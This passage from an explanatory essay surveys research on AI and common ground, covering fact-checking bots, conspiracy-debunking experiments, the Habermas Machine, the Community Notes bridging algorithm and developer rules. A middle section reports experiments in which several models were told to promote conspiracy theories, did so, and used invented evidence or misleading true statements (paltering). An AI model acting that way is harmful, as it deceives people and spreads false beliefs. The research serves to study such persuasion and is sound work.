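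However, people seem to prefer fact-checkers that share their politics. In an experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot, which drew on different web sources. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Both bots labelled most headlines correctly, though the right-leaning one was slightly less accurate.

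If everyone else used the other bot, two random liberals would have the same bot 80% of the time, but a liberal and a conservative would only 39% of the time. The people who share a bot for settling factual disputes would mostly be people who already agree with each other.

Choosing bots along partisan lines could therefore undo the advantage of a public reply. Suppose Ana trusts Perplexity and Ben trusts Grok, and each tags their preferred bot under the post about the flood barrier. If the bots agree, Ana and Ben can both see that their trusted sources reached the same verdict, which is better than having a single verdict. If the bots disagree, Ana and Ben have common knowledge that their sources conflict, and each has a public endorsement to cite against the other.

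Even a correct reply may not settle a dispute if people judge it by which AI system wrote it. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when people knew Grok had written them.

X is also an unusual place to study chatbots. Pew found that 8% of American adults use Grok, compared with 44% who use ChatGPT. People mostly use ChatGPT in private conversations, where others can't see or challenge the answers.

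### The 2026 midterms and the limits of usage logs

The Harvard Ash Center's field report on the 2026 American midterms said that, as of late October, there were no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular group of voters. Campaigns spent at least $137 million on AI-generated advertisements during the midterms, according to a New York Times report. Kotran, who cites both reports, had earlier warned that deepfakes might set off a cascade of crises, and he takes the Ash Center's finding as a reason to reconsider.

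The finding counts against the most dramatic predictions, but it is weak evidence for convergence. It covers only the period before election day, and it concerns fabricated videos rather than the answers chatbots gave to voters. Journalists would report a fake video that fooled a whole state, but probably not a million private answers that each leaned slightly towards the user's view.

The studies of X have a similar limitation. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users had asked Grok only once, and concluded that use was widespread but shallow. Their sample can't establish this. *@Grok Is This True?* implies about 22 million interactions with the two bots over eight months, so a random sample of 169,137 exchanges would often include a frequent user only once.

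Beliefs are even harder to infer from these records. Wack and Warren treat a request as a sign of doubt, but a user who types "is this true?" may already believe the post and want support for it in an argument. They acknowledge that they didn't observe whether anyone accepted Grok's answers, and Bobek and colleagues had no data on whether users trusted the replies. An impression shows only that a reply appeared on a screen, and a like may come from someone who already agreed. If Ben stops posting after Grok says he is wrong, he may have changed his mind, or he may have muted Ana.

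## Experiments in which AI systems change beliefs or mediate between people

Unlike usage logs, an experiment can show whether an AI system changed people's minds, by asking what they believe before and after they talk to it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, did this with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Psychologists had often explained such beliefs by the emotional needs they meet, which would make evidence useless against them. The researchers suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general, because two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence.

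Each participant described a theory and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then responded to the participant's evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes in total. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI system.

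Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who argued with the model than in the control group. Of those who argued with it, 27.4% ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. In both, believers lost about a fifth of their initial confidence. Belief had not significantly recovered when the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Belief fell even among participants who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but by only 5.8 points.

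### A correction and several replications

Those point estimates come from the original analysis, which contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset, and that the analysis hadn't screened participants as the paper described. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted corrected data. Their main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, down from the 2,190 reported in the paper, and the fall in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who wasn't a co-author, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The effect looks secure, though its exact size is less certain.

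The effect of AI conversations on conspiracy beliefs also doesn't seem to depend on awe of AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations reduced these beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human. *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways among 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced such beliefs among 1,224 people who held them. Participants who were initially unfavourable towards Jews also became more favourable.

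New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments on new conspiracy theories, which lack the years of rebuttals that a model can draw on for older ones. One took place in the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and the other shortly after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025. The researchers had 1,514 adults who suspected a plot either talk to a chatbot about it, read a fact sheet with 15 sourced items, or chat about cats and dogs. Compared with the chat about pets, the chatbot lowered confidence in the plot by about seven points, roughly five to seven times the fact sheet's effect. When little evidence was available, the chatbot mostly warned against jumping to conclusions.

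The fact sheet can be the same for everyone, though, whereas the chatbot persuades each person by answering their particular reasons. This gives the fact sheet an advantage for common ground, which the experiments didn't measure.

These studies also did not measure whether two groups came closer together, because they recruited only believers. A fall in belief among believers should still narrow the gap between parties if one party has more of them. Suppose 60% of Ana's party and 10% of Ben's believe that an election was stolen. Believers rate the claim at 80 and everyone else at 20, so the party averages are 56 and 26. In the original analysis, conversations about fraud in the 2020 election lowered belief by 10.6 points. If every believer moved that much, the gap would shrink from 30 points to about 25. But every believer would have to talk with a chatbot that disagrees with them, and these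 experiments don't show whether people would do that outside a study.

### The same skill with the opposite instruction

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told an AI model to argue for or against it. An automated check rated 91% of the theories false. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o after further training had removed almost all its safeguards. When the model argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points from an average of about 55. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points.

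This experiment measures a gap between groups, though the researchers don't present it that way. They assigned participants to the two groups at random, so both groups started with about the same average belief. After each participant had one conversation with the same model, the group averages were roughly 26 points apart.

With its safeguards in place, GPT-4o promoted conspiracies as readily as the version without them, and about as effectively. The last experiment tested four newer models, which the researchers explicitly allowed to invent evidence, and three of them followed their instructions.

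| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build a model that behaves this way, but three of the four companies had not done so.

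Simply instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also helped. It then raised belief in a theory by 4.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against it. In some conversations, the model tried to promote a theory using true facts and ended up rebutting it.

But true statements can mislead. A model could truthfully say that aircraft leave long white trails and that governments have run secret experiments, without mentioning that the trails are condensed water. Such an answer would pass an audit that checked each sentence. Costello and colleagues call misleading people in this way paltering, and they found that even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief. Two neighbours could hear only true statements from the same assistant and reach opposite conclusions.

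In the first experiment, a second conversation reversed the damage by correcting the model's false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction required a researcher who knew exactly who had been misled and about what. Outside a laboratory, usually only the company's records would contain that information.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%, largely because the model gave more information. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

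A later paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Both papers measured how much AI systems persuaded individuals, not whether groups converged. Convergence would depend on whether rival parties used the same system or each ran its own.

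### What people would say in public

A changed belief contributes to common ground only if other people learn of it. In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, 1,272 people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After the model argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. Even with Claude and Grok, which had raised belief by over 20 points, the proportion who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points, and the increase wasn't quite statistically significant.

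Perhaps people are more careful about what they tell others than about what they believe. If so, false beliefs picked up from a chatbot would spread less than the effects on belief suggest.

However, the difference in posting was just as large among people whose beliefs hadn't moved in the direction the model argued. Ben may still believe in the plot and merely stop posting about it. Ana would then see fewer such posts and overestimate how many of her neighbours agree with her. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers didn't want to cause anyone to publish conspiracy theories.

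### Fact-checkers with a political lean

In an early test of AI fact-checks, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's verdicts on news headlines. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines as false, but only 15% of the true ones as true. Its verdicts didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. ChatGPT's verdicts also made people doubt true headlines it had wrongly labelled false.

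Newer systems make fewer mistakes of this kind. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do. Reactions split along party lines for Grok's fact-checks but not for Perplexity's.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, also measured how their left-leaning and right-leaning bots affected people's trust in the news. Each of the 705 participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a scale of 1 to 5, then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated it again. Both bots cited partisan news outlets and, where they could, fact-checking sites. Participants used both bots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

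Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by about one point and lowered trust in false ones by about 0.8. The bots' politics made little difference. The main exception was in the first experiment, where true headlines that didn't suit someone's politics gained less trust if the bot also seemed politically distant. Wrong verdicts also changed trust, which fell by about a point when a bot called a true headline false. No group rated the headlines twice without a bot in between, but ratings rose or fell in line with the verdicts, so the bots very probably caused most of the change.

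This study does allow a comparison between groups. If liberals rate a true headline 3 and conservatives rate it 2, and a fact-check adds a point to each, both groups become more accurate but the gap between them stays the same. The first experiment had a similar result. Conservatives trusted true headlines that had needed fact-checking slightly less than liberals did, and a correct verdict barely changed the difference.

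At the start of the second experiment, liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how much they trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After using the bots they had chosen, conservatives trusted those headlines less than liberals did. The differences are small, but they show why a rise in accuracy can't be used as a measure of convergence. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives' distrust of sites such as Snopes, which the bots cited, may partly explain the gap.

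Warning people about a model's politics may affect how persuasive it is more than the politics themselves do. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had been led to see it as politically biased. He and colleagues never told their participants that the bots leaned left or right, and only listed examples of the news outlets each one used, which may explain most of the difference between the two results. The effect of the warning also means that a politician can make a fact-checker less persuasive without disputing any of its facts, and that experiments run without partisan attacks may overestimate the persuasiveness of systems that have since become partisan targets.

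### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

An AI mediator starts from several people's opinions and looks for something they can all accept, whereas a debunking chatbot moves one person towards a conclusion it starts with. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together on fair terms can reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported its results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

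Typically, about five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate group statements. A second model, which the researchers trained on people's ratings of earlier statements, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the best drafts to show the group. The members criticise the leading statement in writing, and the machine drafts and ranks again, using both the criticisms and the original opinions. The members then judge the revised statement.

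The voting rule matters because a different rule could reward the largest faction. Suppose five neighbours are considering three drafts about a sea wall: build it now, survey the coast first, or never build it.

- Two neighbours rank them now, survey, never.
- Two rank them never, survey, now.
- One ranks them survey, now, never.

If only first choices counted, "now" and "never" would tie with two votes each and "survey" would come last. But in direct contests, three of the five prefer "survey" to "now", and three prefer it to "never". The Habermas Machine would select "survey" because it uses the Schulze method, which always selects a draft that wins all its direct contests, if there is one.

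Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so this is a modest advantage over amateurs, and professional mediators might do better.

Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. On an evenly divided question, four people in a hundred changing sides would have about the same effect. The team found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

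This is the first experiment in this section that set out to measure whether people's views moved closer together. It also addresses the second question about common ground, whether people know that they agree. All five members read the same statement, and each knows that the others read it and had a chance to object.

People can also get on better without agreeing more. In a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, an AI assistant suggested politer or clearer wording to people arguing online about gun control. The conversations improved, but participants' positions on guns didn't change.

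Later work has used AI mediation outside the laboratory. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya et al., 2025) describes a process that ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. About 138 people took part and produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. This agreement is impressive given the war, but all the participants already worked for peace, and there was no comparison group to show what they would have agreed on without AI.

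### Endorsed is not the same as true

The Habermas Machine's ranking does not reward accuracy. Suppose the five neighbours all believe that last winter's flood came from a burst water main, when it actually came from the sea spilling over the wall. The machine could write a clear, fair-minded statement in favour of mending pipes, and all five might endorse it, even though mending pipes would not stop the sea from flooding the street again.

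The cause is similar to that of accommodation, because the Habermas Machine chooses statements that members will probably like. Five people with different views may correct one another's errors, which a lone user can't do, but nobody will correct an error they all share. The method also favours wording vague enough for everyone to accept, so the neighbours may not discover what they disagree about until the council asks how high the wall should be.

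Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts, keep people on topic or moderate a discussion, and that it would need to work alongside something that can, such as the expert briefings that citizens' assemblies usually receive. That is a reasonable reply for questions like the voting age, where people disagree mostly about values, but it is less reassuring for a dispute that began because people don't accept the same experts.

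### From five people to a public

Agreement among five people may fade once they go home. The shift in conspiracy beliefs that Costello and colleagues found in 2024 lasted two months, while most of what Fox News viewers picked up from watching CNN had faded by then. Whether agreement on a group statement lasts is a separate question, because a conspiracy believer who has seen a rebuttal still has the facts, but someone who has left the group is no longer with the people who made compromise seem sensible.

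Agreement may also fail to spread. If a million people took part in groups of five, they would produce 200,000 statements, and nobody would know what the other groups had endorsed.

One alternative is to collect opinions from everybody and publish a short list of statements. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes one such project, Generative Social Choice, which used GPT-4 to write new statements and predict how participants would rate them. The project aims to give every large enough group with similar views a statement it supports. For example, if the list has five statements for 100 people, any 20 who share an opinion should find it there. In one test, 84% of participants said the statement matched to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally.

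A list like this shows people's disagreements without forcing a compromise. Ana might learn that a fifth of the town opposes the wall, and why, which is useful to know before she counts on their help.

Other projects use models to stand in for voters. Lazar and Manuali describe one that used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could take part in decisions on their behalf. Even a perfect prediction would not solve a coordination problem. If a model correctly predicts that Ben supports the sea wall, Ana learns what he wants, but he hasn't promised to act and may not know that anyone is counting on him.

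### The work that disagreement does

Lazar and Manuali have a more basic objection. They argue that people with unequal power and deep moral disagreements need a fair and transparent procedure to reconcile them, and that a well-drafted text can't replace it. Someone who loses a vote on the sea wall knows how she lost and can campaign to reverse the result. If the council adopts a statement that a model predicted she would tolerate, it is much less clear what she could contest. Lazar and Manuali would therefore keep language models well away from formal decisions. They see more promise in using the models to help people find information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

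An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that researchers in this field have concentrated on the wrong kind of group, randomly selected citizens who deliberate once and have no lasting interests in common. It says democracy depends on parties, movements and associations whose members expect to deal with one another again, because that expectation gives the losers a reason to accept defeat and keep taking part.

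Its main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and Black barbershops. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while its Muslim members, the barbershops and some rural members supported the ruling. The coalition held together and the following year helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority. Its organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday, and its leaders for three hours every month, to negotiate their differences.

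ISAIAH's members disagreed about abortion, and a statement that hid the disagreement would have been of little use to them. But they had well-founded expectations about how the others would behave. In the terms of the staircase game, each group was confident enough that the others would turn up. That confidence came from years of meetings, and it is hard to see how an AI system could create it by drafting a good paragraph in a few minutes.

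In the essay's second case, doctors, patients and donor families in the United States took ten years to settle on rules for allocating kidneys for transplant. Nobody was entirely happy with the result, but most of those involved could accept it. An AI mediator might have found the same compromise in an afternoon, but the patients might have trusted it less because they had not fought over it. People died waiting for kidneys during those ten years, however, so a slow process also does harm, which the essay covers only briefly.

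In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and several colleagues base the designers' case for the Habermas Machine on an old dilemma, the difficulty of combining wide participation, serious discussion and political equality. Few people can attend regular evening meetings, and those who can are seldom typical. Confident speakers also dominate a room, whereas the Habermas Machine reads every opinion. In the 2024 experiments, successful statements incorporated dissenters' views while respecting the majority.

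The two sides disagree less than it first appears. The Knight essay calls the Habermas Machine "something genuinely new in the world" and suggests it might help groups with strong competing interests find common purpose. A coalition like ISAIAH could test this by using the machine to draft proposals for some of its Monday meetings and not others, then checking which agreements its members still honoured a year later.

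## Designs and rules for AI systems that support common ground

The Habermas Machine has run mostly in experiments, but Community Notes, the volunteer correction system on X, has a similar aim and has been in public use for years. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both approve of it, a requirement researchers call "bridging". The system began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced their own versions.

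### How Community Notes chooses a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method, which they developed while working at Twitter, as X was then known. A program learns to predict every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Its prediction for user u's rating of note n is

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ.

Here μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how much more lenient than average this user is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on the same scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the prediction when user and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The term iₙ is the note's appeal after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. In the 2022 version, a note qualified for display if iₙ was at least 0.40.

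The program calculates the scale from who agreed with whom in past ratings, without any data on people's politics. The scale closely matches the political left-right divide.

Suppose 80 raters are at +1 on the scale and 20 are at −1, and all are equally lenient. The 80 all give note A a 1, and the 20 all give it a 0, for an average of 0.8. Note B averages 0.7 in each group and overall, so a simple vote would favour note A.

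To remove the effect of viewpoint, let L be μ + iₙ, the rating the program would predict from someone in the middle of the scale. For note A, L + fₙ = 1 and L − fₙ = 0, so L and fₙ are both 0.5. For note B, both sides give 0.7, so L is 0.7 and fₙ is 0. B now scores higher than A. If μ is 0.2, then iₙ is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, and only B passes the threshold.

The sizes of the two camps don't affect the result. If 90 of the 100 raters were on A's side, A's average would rise to 0.9, enough to pass Twitter's earlier rule that 84% of ratings had to be "helpful", but L would still be 0.5. The working program differs slightly from this example. It penalises a large iₙ five times as heavily as a large fₙ, so it attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint, and a note with few ratings seldom scores high.

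A reader who knows the rule can also tell from a displayed note that people on the other side accepted it. If Ana and Ben distrust each other's sources, knowing this may be more useful to them than the note itself.

But bridging measures acceptance rather than truth. Suppose note A correctly states that a vaccine doesn't cause autism, and the 20 reject it. Other readers would never see it, while a false note that both sides found plausible would be shown. In practice, false notes seem to be rare. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. The rule probably does more harm by keeping accurate notes from appearing.

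Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading tweets with or without notes. In the April 2022 round, notes the program had scored highly made people about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In a separate test during ordinary use, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the tweets.

### Notes that come late or never

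*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X showed only 10.0% of them to the public, and 30.2% of those later disappeared when their status changed. A person may therefore read a note on Monday that a friend can't find under the same post on Tuesday.

Research summarised in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never got one that raters judged helpful. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes judged helpful had been broadly declining since May 2024. *Community Notes* (2025), which compares languages, found that raters judged 5.83% of Polish notes and 6.86% of Dutch notes helpful, compared with an average of 10.9% for languages with more than 1,000 notes.

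Wack and Warren explain that in March 2022 Twitter stopped giving a status to notes that confirm a post, after raters kept objecting that the post didn't need a note. Twitter later resumed giving these notes a status, but they still can't reach the "helpful" status required for display.

The notes that do appear are slow to arrive. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note, and an average of 65.7 hours. A post has typically reached 80% of its audience after about 15 hours, so most people who see a misleading post see it without the note, and later readers can't assume that everyone has read the correction.

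### AI systems as note writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and AI systems should write notes, but only people should rate the notes. X accepted the first AI note writer in September 2025.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, which X labelled as AI-written and volunteers rated like any others. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI notes scored about 10 points higher among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about one point higher among right-leaning raters. Raters' comments suggested that they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced.

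Yet X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes usually came first. The AI notes collected a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51, which put the AI notes at a disadvantage. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, but the shares that would have qualified for display did not differ significantly.

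Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI (the company that makes Grok), report that their AI writer proposed 41% of all notes in June 2026 and wrote 52% of those that X displayed. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no human-written proposal, so many of them might have had no note if AI had not written one. These are the company's own figures, and the before-and-after comparison can't show how many notes people would have written without AI.

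The AI note writer starts with posts that users have questioned, including those where someone asked "@grok is this true?". One model predicts which of these posts could get a note that is displayed. Two versions of Grok research the posts and draft notes, and other models discard drafts that raters would probably reject. After submission, a program checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that look unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

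This saves volunteers' time, but it steers the writer towards whatever raters will accept, much as human ratings steer chatbots towards agreeing with users. The raters here disagree with one another, which helps keep the writer from flattering one side but doesn't protect against an error both sides share. The writer may also now withdraw a true note that one side dislikes before most volunteers have seen it.

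Even if an AI system wrote every note instantly, about half of the delay would remain. For health notes, *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median of roughly six to seven hours before someone proposes a note, and about as long again before raters reach a verdict.

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 19,146 versions up to early May. Feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when it challenged a draft's main claim. But X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, apparently because too few volunteers took part. Producing more drafts with AI doesn't replace the human judgement that gives a displayed note its meaning.

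### Five tools beyond social media

*Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes extending notes to the whole internet. A browser would show a short card beside a questionable claim. An AI model would predict which cards a broad range of readers would find helpful, so a card could appear before anyone had rated it. Forethought estimates the cost at 1 to 10 cents for a text the length of a tweet, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Getting people to adopt and trust the tool would be harder.

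The design could also undermine common ground, because the model's predictions would depend on where the content appears, and so on who is likely to read it. The same claim could carry different cards on conservative and liberal sites. Whoever ran the model could also pass off their own preferences as a consensus of readers, because the cards would appear before any readers had agreed.

Another of Forethought's tools, rhetoric highlighting, would underline loaded language, selective quotation and misused citations as people read. It would split a text into claims, check the works the text cites, and flag the most serious problems. Forethought's example uses five calls to a model for every sentence, which comes to about three million tokens (the word fragments that models process) for an hour's reading. That would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. The tool would be easy to slant.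 If it flagged "tax grab" but not "fair share", its users would come to believe that only one party manipulates them.

Reliability tracking would grade public figures on the accuracy of their statements and whether they kept their promises. A program would collect a politician's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and check them against primary sources or later events. People with poor scores might sue or promote rival trackers. They might also protect their scores by deleting old mistakes or saying nothing interesting, so Forethought proposes tracking those habits too.

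Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources the tracker relies on for controversial subjects. More people might then accept the tool, but Ana and Ben could get opposite ratings of the same mayor.

Forethought would also test AI systems for what it calls epistemic virtue. A "flip test" gives a model the same scenario twice, swapping the ideology or company involved, to check whether the model's judgement changes. Other tests would measure whether its stated confidence is justified. Suppose 60% of a model's claims of a certain kind are true, and its penalty for each claim is the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). Its average penalty is 0.33 if it states 90% confidence in each claim, but 0.24 if it states the accurate 60%. Developers could train their models to pass particular tests, so Forethought would vary them.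 Developers who pay for the tests might also influence what they measure.

The last tool, provenance tracing, would let a reader follow a claim back to its original evidence. It could expose correlated error, for example by showing that a hundred websites reporting a closed bridge all rely on one post. But mistakes accumulate along the chain. If a program identifies each source correctly 95% of the time, it traces a five-link chain correctly only about 77% of the time. The tool would also have little use until it covered many claims, which makes it hard to start. Once complete, a record of who first made each claim could help a government find its critics.

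Forethought expects these tools to help mainly by deterring people from lying. That requires many people to use them, but most won't seek them out, so Forethought suggests building them into platforms and browsers that people already use. Wide use also matters for common ground, because if a correction reaches only a few people, they can't assume their neighbours have seen it.

### Trustworthy agents and shared assistants

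In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research consider AI systems that pursue knowledge without constant human direction and shape what people know. They argue that such systems should be competent, open to being proved wrong, and honest about their limits. A competent system would distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and keep up as facts change.

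To be open to correction, a system would have to show its evidence and specify what would change its conclusion. For example, an assistant could cite the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's latest bulletin, including when it was issued, and state that only a new bulletin from the Center would lift the warning. A user who received a conflicting answer could then check it against the bulletin.

Marchal and colleagues concede that a model's account of its own reasoning may be a plausible story made up afterwards. A link to a bulletin avoids this problem because readers can check the bulletin without knowing how the model reasoned. For disputes between AI systems, Marchal and colleagues suggest keeping standard logs of questions and sources, which a third "verifier" system could examine. But if the verifier was trained on the same data as the other two, it may repeat their mistakes.

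An assistant that several people consult together could build common ground directly, because everyone would get the same answer and see the others get it. But developers have designed most assistants for one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when other people become involved with these assistants. Chat formats usually have a single "user" role, and training usually reduces people's preferences to a single score. An assistant may therefore mistake a guest's remark for an instruction from its owner, or reveal one person's stored information to another.

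Suppose Ana brings her assistant to a street meeting about the sea wall. If it tailors its answers to what it has stored about her, the group will share an answer without knowing that it is slanted toward her. Chen and colleagues included only studies that gave evidence or arguments for some risk, so their review can't show how often sharing an assistant goes well.

### What developers and the US government require

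OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, addresses accommodation most directly. Under its 2025 versions, the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not change with the user's phrasing. The model may acknowledge why someone holds a view, but it shouldn't change its position just to agree. The Spec also forbids steering users towards an agenda, including by selective emphasis or by refusing to engage with controversial topics.

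Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not deceive people, even with technically true statements or selective framing. On contested political questions, it should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself, as a judge or civil servant would. Where the evidence is clear, it should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. Businesses that build products on Claude can adjust some of these defaults.

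A US executive order that Donald Trump signed in July 2025 applies only to AI models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

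The three sets of rules have much in common on factual questions. A model that exaggerated doubts about climate change for sceptics would violate all of them. But a published rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves. In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5's opinions on abortion shifted, which seems to conflict with the Model Spec's position on agreeing with users. Claude gives its opinion mainly to strongly conservative users, which seems to conflict with its constitution's call for even-handedness.

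### The same facts, told differently

Together, these rules and proposals imply a demanding standard for giving everyone the same facts. The Model Spec's principle covers what an answer asserts, while Anthropic's also covers what the answer leaves out. Omissions matter because a model can mislead with true statements alone, as Costello and colleagues found. Ana and Ben both need any fact that would change a reader's conclusion, even if one of them won't like it. Their answers also need to express the same degree of confidence. If Ana's assistant calls a flood likely and Ben's calls it possible, Ana and Ben will plan differently even if both answers rely on the same forecast.

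Answers must still change when the facts do. Two people who ask about a tsunami warning four minutes apart should get different replies if the Center cancelled the warning in between. The kind of evidence trail that Marchal and colleagues propose would help them tell whether the facts had changed or the answers contradicted each other.

AI systems can vary their tone, vocabulary and level of detail within these limits. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude choose what to emphasise and deliver hard news kindly, as long as it doesn't mislead. For example, Claude can explain border documents by comparing them to a library card without changing any facts.

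ChatGPT gave Republican and Democratic personas different lists of the world's biggest problems. This case is harder to judge because no fact determines the right order, but a reader who sees only one list may take it as neutral. The Model Spec's rule against selective emphasis counts against tailoring such a list without telling the reader.

Forethought's flip test could check whether an assistant meets this standard, but users would still not know what it tells other people. None of the three sets of rules requires developers to show users this. Ana can read what OpenAI promises everyone, but she can't see whether the answer Ben got was consistent with that promise. Displayed notes and traceable sources come closer to making answers public. Showing Ana's private conversations to her neighbours would create the privacy risks that Chen and colleagues describe. To coordinate, she needs to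 know what the assistant tells people who ask about the warning and roughly how many are likely to ask, but not who they are.

### Who controls the reference

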